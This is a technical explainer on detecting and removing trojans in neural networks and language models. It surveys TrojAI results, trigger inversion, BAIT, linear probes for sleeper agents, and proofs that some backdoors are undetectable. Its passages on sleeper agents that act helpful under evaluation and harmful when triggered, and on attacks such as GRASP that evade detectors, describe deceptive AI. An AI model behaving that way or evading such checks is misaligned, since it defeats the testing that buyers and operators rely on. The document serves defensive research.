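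The tester repeats this for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 40 kinds of road sign, and 39 of them need a mask of about 400 pixels while "speed limit" needs 30. Neural Cleanse measures how far each mask's size is from the median, relative to the typical distance, and flags a label whose mask is abnormally small. This comparison needs a reasonable number of labels, because two masks, such as those for "soldier" and "civilian", are too few to establish what size is normal.

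Running a full search for each label is slow. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, works on one label at a time and keeps returning to those whose masks are small or shrinking fast. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Tracking how fast masks shrink can help because the attacker's label may not have the smallest mask at first. In one TrojAI model, its mask was still larger than many others after five rounds and only later became the smallest.

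Object detectors make the search much larger, because the tester also has to guess which of the many boxes in a picture the trojan affects. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model on a round where TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN first pushes every box towards the target label for a few steps, then continues with only the boxes that respond most. It finishes in a few hundred seconds. On 594 models from two rounds, it averaged 0.94 accuracy, against 0.61 for the adapted versions of older scanners.

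A search of this kind finds only the type of trigger it was designed to find. Searching for a small mask suits a sticker but not a colour filter, which changes every pixel, so later methods search among the model's internal features instead. SRI built a search for trojans that need two triggers at once, one in an image and one in a question about it. Searching for both together raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. Attackers can also design trojans that evade these searches. Researchers at Indiana University designed an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, and it got past searches of the Neural Cleanse type.

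### When the input is text

The search for an image trigger works because a pixel can change gradually, for example by becoming slightly more yellow. The algorithm makes a tiny change, checks whether the model moves towards the target label, and continues in that direction if it does. Text can't be changed this way because there is no word halfway between "tank" and "truck". A language model also first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and this step has no gradient to show which direction to search in. Trying every phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 30,000 words gives 27 trillion possible three-word triggers.

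PICCOLO, also from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, gets round this by letting the search use blends of words. It inserts an unknown word into some sample sentences and represents it as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. In simplified form, the model receives

$$e = \sum_i p_i e_i, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that stands for word $i$. The blend might begin as a little of everything. Since the probabilities can change by small amounts, the algorithm can adjust them gradually until the model misclassifies the sentences. PICCOLO also replaces the chopping into tokens with matrix multiplications that give the same result for real words.

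PICCOLO's search produces a list of words that probably belong to the trigger. These words may not activate the trojan, since the real trigger could be a phrase of unknown length. Instead of requiring the full trigger, PICCOLO classifies a model as trojaned if it reacts unusually strongly to the presence of any single word on the list. In tests on 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, PICCOLO achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

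That works for models that sort text into a few categories. A chatbot has no fixed labels, so the tester doesn't know what output to search for. The same team's BAIT looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a trojan makes a model write "Click this link for more information", followed by a malicious address. After the word "Click", a clean model might continue in many ways, depending on what the user asked. The trojaned model has memorised one sentence and, given the first word, tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

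BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a first word $v_1$, adds it after $n$ ordinary prompts $x_i$, and computes the average probability of each possible next token:

$$\bar{p}(v_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(v_k \mid x_i, v_1, \ldots, v_{k-1})$$

BAIT has probably found a planted sentence if the best continuation stays highly probable at every step, whatever the prompt was about. It scored 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with an average of 0.61 for five adapted older methods.

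That is impressive, but it applies only to trojans that output a fixed sentence. A trojan that makes a model omit one convoy from its summaries has no fixed output, because each summary is different.

### Scores across TrojAI

Some rounds allow a direct comparison between the two families. These are the best ROC-AUC scores that the teams' chapters in the TrojAI report give for each:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
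| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed maze, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, random maze, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
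| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. Results from the harder object-detection round and the mixed text round support this. Weight analysis did better on the 2022 image round, whose models were derived from pre-trained ones. The botnet result should worry anyone who wants to protect a military network with AI, because both types of method ranked the clean model as more suspect than the trojaned one in nearly three of every ten pairs.

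NIST's test sets were large enough to make most of the bigger gaps believable. The third image round had 288 test models, and the text rounds had 480 for judging review sentiment, 384 for picking out names, 360 for answering questions and 420 for mixed tasks. The teams had 238 and 222 models to train their detectors on in the two reinforcement-learning rounds.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, and the models in this test had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. A trojaned model heads into the lava when it sees the trigger. SRI's detector measured how much each square in view affected the model's choice of move, without reconstructing the trigger. Clean models treated lava as something to avoid, but trojaned models lacked that aversion even when no trigger was present. The detector scored 0.99 on the first maze and, without retuning, 0.98 on the second. Most military systems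 are more complex than these mazes, so the results are little evidence of how well the detector would work on a drone's navigation software.

BAIT scored 1.00 on the language-model round of April 2024, and again on a revised version of the round at its first attempt. BAIT's own evaluation included only 12 models from that round, all copies of the same seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion generally worked better on models trained from scratch, and BAIT doesn't subtract the base model, so knowing the base may have helped it less than it would help weight analysis. The results from this round don't show how BAIT would do on a model whose trojan dates from its original training.

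### Do several detectors work better than one?

If detectors make different mistakes, a vote among them should beat any single one. Take three detectors that are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and all make the same mistakes, a vote among them is also right only 80% of the time. TrojAI's detectors were closer to this than one would like. In each of the first nine rounds, the average correlation between the outputs of the better detectors was between 0.68 and 0.87.

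NIST researchers studied combinations of detectors twice and reached rather different conclusions. In the first study, they fed the detectors' outputs into a second model that learned how much weight to give each. On models held back for a final check, a combination had the lowest cross-entropy in five of the nine rounds. In the round on picking out names, it scored 0.188, against 0.322 for the best single detector. But one combination scored 0.701 on question answering, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The researchers concluded that the best single detectors were more reliable.

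The second study looked for small groups of detectors that differed from one another, and reported that combining detectors from several teams was especially useful. For the third image round, it started with 17 detectors from three teams. When all 17 were combined, no single detector mattered much, probably because each team had submitted several near-copies. The researchers narrowed the set to five, with at least one from each team. One team's detectors gave little more than a yes or no, while another's gave finely graded probabilities, so a very low score from one detector could outweigh a high score from another.

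These results are at least partly compatible, since the third image round was also one of the best for combinations in the first study. A buyer would probably gain more from two or three detectors that work on different principles than from a dozen versions of the same one, and should check on fresh models that the combination beats its best single detector.

### Newer tests for language models

Some of the recent work starts from a different observation, which is that language models memorise unusual training examples. SRI used this in TrojAI. Its detector looked for pairs of phrases $x$ and $y$ where the first makes the second surprisingly likely:

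$$\text{score}(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

A trigger and its planted response should score highly, since the response would be rare without the trigger. This method also scored 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round.

In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft extended the idea with a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. It gets the suspect model to generate text that may include some of the poisoned training examples, and collects phrases that recur. It then tests each phrase as a possible trigger by checking how it changes the model's outputs and attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim.

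*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output trojans and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as one in five. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a trojan that produced insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so even the largest was small by current standards.

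A separate experiment casts doubt on the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trojan responds to text that is obsessive about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short passages without a prompt, and only one was related to the trojan. A tester could generate many thousands of passages, so a low rate needn't make the step fail. The kind of trigger seems the bigger difficulty, because an obsessive tone has no fixed phrase that would recur. The experiment covered only one trojan and didn't include Microsoft's full scanner.

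Other tests examine the model while it runs. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to be helpful during evaluation and harmful in another context, for example when the prompt gives a different year. Such a trigger looks ordinary. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers $h$, its activations. A linear probe is a simple formula, $w \cdot h + b$, that a tester fits to those numbers so that a high result indicates the model is about to misbehave.

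*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected triggered trojans with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, including some fitted on general contrasting examples that didn't include the trigger. That score is remarkable, but it comes from sleeper agents that researchers built for the purpose. A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it could warn an operator in the field, but a buyer who ran it on clean inputs before accepting the model would learn very little.

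Some tests work without access to the model's weights. The BAIT team tested three closed OpenAI models, which it had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT needs only the probabilities of possible next tokens, so it can work wherever a vendor provides them. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The test converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how far they are from a safe baseline. It also adds questions with known answers to check whether the model still responds normally. The paper claims 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms on a published sleeper-agent model. Like a probe, the test can raise an alarm only once the behaviour has changed, when the model may already have given the harmful answer.

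| Test | Access needed | Cost | Model types | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight analysis | Weights, plus many similar models known to be clean or trojaned | Often minutes for a whole batch; building the example models costs far more | Image, text, malware and game-playing models | 0.99 or above in several TrojAI rounds, but 0.75 on the harder object-detection round |
| Trigger inversion | Weights and some clean inputs | Minutes to many hours per model | Image classifiers, object detectors, text classifiers | About 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 text models |
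| BAIT | Probabilities of next tokens | A search from every token in the vocabulary | Language models whose trojan has a fixed output | 0.98 on 125 models |
| Trigger in the Haystack | Weights | Generating and scoring text, with no retraining | Language models up to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 poisoned models caught, no alarms on 13 clean ones |
| Linear probes | Activations while the model runs | Very low per input once fitted | Language models | Above 0.99 on purpose-built sleeper agents |
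| Semantic drift | Answers only, plus a safe baseline | Low | Language models | 92.5% accuracy, by the paper's own account |

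## What does a clean test result prove?

Even when a detector has an excellent ROC-AUC, a buyer can still be unsure whether a particular model it has cleared contains a trojan. The probability that it does depends partly on how common trojaned models were before testing.

### How common are trojaned models?

Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and clears 95% of clean ones, and a defence ministry runs it on 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a trojan. No ministry buys that many models, but the number keeps the arithmetic simple. The detector catches 90 of the 100 trojaned models. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the models it flags have trojans.

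If one model in ten has a trojan, the detector raises 13,500 alarms, and 9,000 of them (two thirds) are real. It clears 86,500 models, including 1,000 (about 1.2%) that have a trojan.

| Share of models with a trojan | Alarms that are real | Cleared models that still have a trojan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 9.5% |

The bottom row is the closest to TrojAI, where roughly half of the 19,264 models had a trojan. An alarm in a TrojAI round was therefore much more likely to be correct than the same alarm would be in an organisation that rarely receives a trojaned model.

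If $\pi$ is the share of models with a trojan, $s$ the share of trojans that the detector catches and $c$ the share of clean models that it clears, then

$$P(\text{trojan} \mid \text{cleared}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)c}$$

Nobody knows $\pi$ for the models that armed forces buy, so nobody can calculate this probability for a real purchase. But the tester does know that a clean result divides the odds of a trojan by $c/(1-s)$, which is 9.5 for this detector, whatever the odds were before the test.

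Even that figure holds only if the trojan resembles the ones the tester used to measure the 90%. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can keep adjusting a trojan until the detector misses it. If the detector flags only 5% of that attacker's trojans, the same rate at which it flags clean models, a clean result doesn't change the odds that the model has a trojan.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

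A buyer could skip the detector and simply run the model many times. Suppose it handles 3,000 ordinary inputs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\%$$

The tester can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on no more than about one in 1,000 ordinary inputs. The claim is sound if the tester drew the test inputs at random from the same mix that the model will receive in service.

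The claim can also be true of a trojaned model. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million, the chance that 3,000 inputs include it is 0.3%. The tester would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of drawing it, and more to see it work if it works only some of the time. If the trigger is a patch that nobody wears until the attacker needs it, no number of ordinary inputs will include it.

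*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap for a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan model. The company could rig the model to approve anyone who makes a tiny change to the amount requested, then sell customers the method for making that change.

Trigger inversion searches for triggers on purpose, but an empty search rules out only the types of trigger it was designed to find.

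### Detectors that fit one round

TrojAI's evaluators tested whether detectors that worked well on one set of models also worked well on another. They took the detectors submitted to three image rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. This should have been an easy test, since all the models were image classifiers.

Reese and colleagues report that many detectors did poorly on models from other rounds. A team from the chip designer Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. SRI's February detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the earlier two. A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers improved with each round, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and passably on the December ones. So a detector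 can work on new models, though by then this team had three rounds of example models to learn from.

Some detectors were also overfitted to the models they were trained on. In the February round, three successive submissions from the Perspecta team scored very well on the public training models and poorly on the hidden models NIST had kept back. The next submission did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. A developer who reported only training scores would have picked the wrong detector. But scores on the main hidden set were not much better than on a second hidden set, so the teams hadn't learned the answers through repeated submissions.

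A later analysis found that many detectors worked well despite changes in architecture and source data, but were extremely sensitive to factors such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. A buyer usually doesn't know a vendor's learning rate, so can't tell whether the model falls within the range where the detector works.

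Small choices by the attacker can matter just as much. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) fitted linear probes to trojaned language models that NIST had trained for the April 2024 round. When the attacker's response immediately followed the trigger in the training examples, the best probe for each trojan averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the average fell to 0.865.

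### Clean models that raise alarms

Natural trojans are a different problem, which Reese and colleagues illustrate with a model that labels aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools in its training pictures often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An adversary who noticed this could build a soccer field on a base to disguise it as a school.

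If a detector reacts to that shortcut, it raises an alarm on a model that nobody tampered with. If it doesn't, it correctly reports no planted trojan, but the adversary can still fool the model. So even a trojan-free model may have a weakness that works like a trigger.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly judged to have trojans. These made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds. In one round of review-sentiment classifiers, they were 36 out of 252. Agreement among several teams' detectors is therefore weaker evidence of a trojan than it may seem.

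The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs designed to fool it. A vendor's model might therefore come under suspicion more often because the vendor took this precaution. In the sentiment round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and the researchers did not establish that the misjudged models contained a shortcut anyone could exploit.

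The researchers looked directly for such shortcuts in the traffic sign classifiers from September 2022 by searching for patches that would make a model misread a sign. They found some in clean models, but these patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. They concluded that natural trojans did not seem to have distorted the programme's scores. That conclusion is well supported only for this round, in which just one of the 108 clean models had misled half of the detectors. The same experiment would have been more useful in the rounds with a 14% rate.

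The laboratory also trained a model on more than a million satellite images and looked for circumstances that changed its error rate. The error rate on military facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The researchers had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, but the difference was more than 14 standard errors, far too large to be explained by that search. The hour itself may not have caused the difference, because the method assumes that time of day is independent of factors such as location and cloud cover, and this may not hold for real satellite images.

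### Weaker trojans

Most of the trojans in TrojAI worked nearly every time, because NIST left out models whose triggers were unreliable. A real attacker may not need that. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the target passes ten cameras, the chance that it works at least once is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

assuming that each camera is an independent try. An unreliable trojan also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant, and it might leave fainter traces for a detector to find.

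SEI tested that last possibility on models that NIST had trained and then rejected. The first group came from the August 2023 round, in which models answered questions about a passage of text. To qualify for that round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely its answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. SEI ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so weak trojans in this round were almost as easy to detect as strong ones.

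A model qualified for the April 2024 language-model round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. SEI also collected 12 models in which no trigger met that threshold and ran each team's best detector on them. Four of these detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their scores on the weaker trojans varied widely, and one was roughly at the level of guessing.

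These samples are tiny. The official test set also had only 12 models, and unlike many earlier rounds this one had no second hidden set to check the scores against. If half of the 12 had a trojan, a perfect detector had caught six out of six. By the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 trials, a detector could do that and still miss up to 39% of similar trojans:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 39\%$$

SEI had also picked each team's top submission, which favours lucky ones. A drop from a perfect score to guessing is hard to explain by chance alone, but 12 models are too few to show how often it would happen. The results also don't show how weak a trojan must be to escape detection, because a "weaker" trigger here could have worked 94% of the time or far less often. A perfect score in that round is therefore little evidence about trojans whose triggers work less than 95% of the time.

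### Can an attacker make a trojan undetectable?

Better detectors and bigger samples would help with all the problems described so far. But Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, some trojans would escape any detector.

Their definition compares an honestly trained model $h$ with a trojaned one $\tilde{h}$. A test $D$ examines a model and answers 1 if it thinks there is a trojan. The trojan is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time,

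$$\big|P(D(\tilde{h}) = 1) - P(D(h) = 1)\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

where $n$ measures the size of the attacker's secret key, and $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other power as the key grows. Any feasible test would then raise an alarm on the trojaned model almost exactly as often as on the honest one.

The first method works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the model and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker's answer replaces the model's. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography already depends on them.

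This covers a tester who can only query the model. A tester who has the weights still can't find an input that triggers the trojan, but might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

The second method does cover testers who hold the weights, and even the training data, but only for two simple types of network. One has a single hidden layer and computes

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

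Training adjusts only the $w_i$. The $g_i$ are fixed lists of random numbers, which the attacker draws from a doctored source so that they line up very slightly with a secret direction. Adding a small secret pattern to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the model's answer. Telling the doctored numbers from random ones would require solving lattice problems, which are also the basis of much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The other network replaces the cosine with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables (sparse PCA).

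An army's vehicle detector differs from these networks because it has many layers, and training changes all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which is about multi-layer image classifiers, points out that the 2022 proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" therefore goes further than their theorem does for a buyer who has the weights. The theorem also shows only that undetectable trojans can exist, and TrojAI's detectors found many ordinary ones.

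### Later results and a reply

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theorem to larger networks and any training method, provided the developer then obfuscates the model by scrambling its program so that nobody can work out how it operates. The proof needs a very strong form of obfuscation that is still far too slow to use. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated models.

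*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a method for planting backdoors in deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. The later layers must not make small changes very large or cause them to vanish, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are. Even with all the weights and unlimited computing power, a tester trying to tell whether a network has the backdoor can beat guessing by only about $\sqrt{m/n}$, which shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

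Unlike the trojan in the stop sign, theirs lets the attacker change an input greatly while barely changing the model's output, so a system that matches images might treat two quite different pictures as the same. Nobody can feasibly find such a pair of inputs without the secret. Even finding one by brute force would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model, because untampered networks of this type contain such pairs too.

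Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 method for cosine networks, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out. The trojan is undetectable, but someone without the secret key can efficiently find adversarial examples that work better than the trojan does, so it gives its owner no power that an outsider lacks.

| Method | Models covered | What the tester may have | What the undetectability proof assumes |
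| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital signature (2022) | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions |
| Doctored random numbers (2022) | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Hard lattice problems, or sparse PCA for ReLU |
| Obfuscation (2024) | Any model that the developer obfuscates | Weights | One-way functions and strong obfuscation |
| Doctored first layer (2026) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | Nothing about computing power |

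In all four, the attacker controls the training or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only put poisoned examples into the training data. Only the labels reveal the secret rule for what counts as a trigger, so the attack works only if the model can learn the rule from labelled examples. In that case, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too.

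Kaneko tried this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. With an easy secret key, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. With a cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance.

This helps after an attack, when investigators may have examples of the trigger. It helps much less before deployment, because the buyer has none. Kaneko says the results concern reconstructing the rule, not detecting a trojan. They do suggest that an army should worry more about cryptographic trojans from a dishonest contractor than from a stranger who posts mislabelled pictures online. TrojAI did not settle how well detectors would work against such trojans from either source, since Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure trojans among the attacks that still need a defence.

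### What a tester can claim

A tester can't defend the claim that a model has no trojan, but can defend a narrower one. Suppose the tester builds 200 reference models with the same architecture and base model as the suspect model, and plants a trojan in half of them. Every trigger is a phrase of one to three words that activates the trojan at least 95% of the time. The detector, which has access to the weights, flags 90 of the 100 trojaned models and five of the 100 clean ones. It doesn't flag the suspect model.

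The tester can then report that the suspect model passed a test that catches 83% to 94% of trojans of this kind and raises false alarms on 2% to 11% of clean models. These are 95% confidence ranges for samples of 100. The report has to give these error rates and the alarm threshold, not just a ROC-AUC. It also has to describe the triggers, the type of model and the tester's access, since the error rates could change with any of them.

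The undetectability theorem doesn't undermine a claim like this, because the claim doesn't cover cryptographic trojans. The claim also doesn't cover a four-word trigger, a trigger that works half the time, or a trojan that was already in the base model. If the buyer is worried about any of these last three, the tester has to build reference models that contain them and measure the detector again.

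## Can a trojan be removed, and should every model be treated as if it had one?

Mitigation disables or weakens a trojan while keeping the model useful. It could help a buyer who detects a trojan, who could otherwise discard the model, but the model may have been expensive and the alarm may be false. It could also help when a buyer finds nothing, because the search may have missed a trojan.

### Filtering the inputs

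The least invasive mitigation leaves the model unchanged and adds a rejection filter, which detects inputs that may contain a trigger and refuses to give an answer for them. Reese and colleagues describe two such filters, DUBIOUS and DBMAP, which the TrojAI contractor Peraton built. Both make many small changes to a set of clean inputs and record how the model's outputs change. They then compare the model's response to each new input with that record and reject the input if the response falls too far outside the normal range. The filters work better when their designers make assumptions about the trigger, for example that it is a colour filter and not a sticker.

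A rejected input gets no classification. An attacker could no longer make a vehicle detector mistake a tank for a truck, but could still prevent it from classifying any image that contains the trigger. Rejecting inputs helps the army only if a person then looks at the rejected images.

Purification tries to remove the trigger from an input while preserving the model's correct answer. Many image triggers consist of sharp edges and fine detail, so a Boston University team blurred each picture before passing it to the model. The team also used a Fourier transform to separate each picture into coarse and fine patterns, then rebuilt it without the fine ones. Blurring would do little against a trigger such as a red car, and it might erase a distant vehicle that the detector is supposed to find.

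### Changing the model

Model correction changes the weights, usually before deployment. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, which may remove the trojan. Pruning deletes neurons that the trojan seems to use, such as those in the BadNets experiments that became active only when the yellow square was in the picture. Fine-pruning combines the two methods. Pruning reduces accuracy if the model also uses those neurons for its intended task.

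Selective Amnesia, from Peraton and Indiana University, is meant to remove a trojan without the defender having to find it first. A buyer with a suspect traffic sign classifier takes some clean photographs of signs, gives them random labels, so that a stop sign might be labelled a yield sign, and trains the model on them. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The model forgets how to read signs, and ideally it forgets the trojan too. The buyer then trains it on a small set of correctly labelled photographs. The model relearns the signs, but none of the photographs shows a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", so nothing in them teaches it the trojan again.

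Reese and colleagues report that Selective Amnesia outperformed earlier treatments on image and text models. The method needs far less data than training from scratch, presumably because the model keeps some general ability to process images. If so, the model might also keep remnants of the trojan.

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). One method, attention distillation, trains the student to match the teacher's inner layers while learning its answers from the correct labels. The defender can make a teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on clean pictures, which should weaken the trojan. The original suspect model becomes the student. For each clean picture $x_i$ with label $z_i$, the defender computes a map $A^l(x_i)$ of where in the picture the neurons in layer $l$ respond most strongly. The student then trains to minimise

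$$\sum_i \Big[ L(F_S(x_i), z_i) + \beta \sum_l \lVert A_S^l(x_i) - A_T^l(x_i) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

where $S$ is the student, $T$ is the teacher and $\beta$ sets how much the maps count. The first term keeps the answers right. The second changes the inner layers, where neurons that serve the trojan may hardly affect the answers on clean pictures. Reese and colleagues write that attention distillation can neutralise trojans with 5% of the clean training data. A buyer who received only the weights may not have even that.

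A related method distils a large model into a smaller one. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, which came out before the final report, TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, called this method "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers. The final report is more cautious, calling complete removal an unsolved problem and warning that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

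### Fidelity

A treatment that destroys the model also destroys the trojan, so a useful score has to count both the attack success removed and the performance kept. TrojAI multiplies them and calls the result Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{ASR_{\text{before}} - ASR_{\text{after}}}{ASR_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a treatment cuts attack success from 0.95 to 0.10 and clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.86. Then

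$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{0.95 - 0.10}{0.95} \times \frac{0.86}{0.90} = 0.895 \times 0.956 = 0.855$$

Despite a high Fidelity of 0.855, the trigger still works one time in ten, so it has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. Multiplying the two terms can also give very different failures the same score. A treatment scores 0.5 whether it removes the whole trojan and half the accuracy, or half the trojan and none of the accuracy. Reese and colleagues leave the end-user to decide how much trojan removal and accuracy loss are acceptable.

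A buyer can't calculate Fidelity for a suspect model, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger. The buyer has to rely on scores from reference models with known trojans and assume that the treatment works equally well on the suspect model.

### What TrojAI's treatments achieved

SRI International got the best image results with a small neural network that compares the suspect model's activations on a new picture with those on 300 clean reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures, while the other replaces the activations with corrected ones that should lead to the right label. The figures below are averages after treatment, with simple weight pruning for comparison.

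| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rejection | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues also report 0.97 for activation correction in one table, but 0.94 fits the other figures better if about half the models had trojans.

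The test conditions favoured SRI's system. It learned from 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with patch-triggered trojans, and from up to 20 poisoned examples per model. The round's hidden test set had only 24 models. In a separate comparison, replacing the reference pictures with ones from another domain raised attack success from 0.18 to 0.29 and lowered the accuracy of clean models from 0.97 to 0.91. An army would have to build many trojaned vehicle detectors before it could use this method to protect its real ones.

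Language models did much worse. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a test on 21 models based on Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights) and Gemma 2 (two billion). NIST planted trojans with attack success rates of about 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and gave each treatment an hour per model. The teams' software received the model but no test prompts. In place of clean accuracy, NIST used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects in which guessing scores about 0.25. These are four of the entries on the leaderboard:

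| Entry | Attack success after treatment | MMLU, trojaned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest Fidelity | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Second highest Fidelity | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| NIST's example submission | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The entry that cut attack success most also lowered the models' exam scores to the level of guessing. The top-ranked entry kept the models useful, but the triggers still worked two-thirds of the time.

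Even the top entry's score of 0.52 overstates how well it removes trojans. For a clean model, TrojAI sets the first term of Fidelity to 1, so leaving the model untouched earns a perfect score. The leaderboard's exam averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had trojans and nine were clean, so doing nothing would score about 9/21, or 0.43. NIST's example submission seems to have done almost nothing, since attack success stayed near the average of the planted rates, yet it scored 0.45, which is 0.07 below the top entry.

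The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest with different rules, produced much better results. In the final results, published in February 2026, the top team scored 90.98 out of 100, compared with 87.45 for a reference model that had never been trojaned. According to the contest's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, entrants had no training data, no knowledge of the trojan and no clean reference model, which is close to a real buyer's position.

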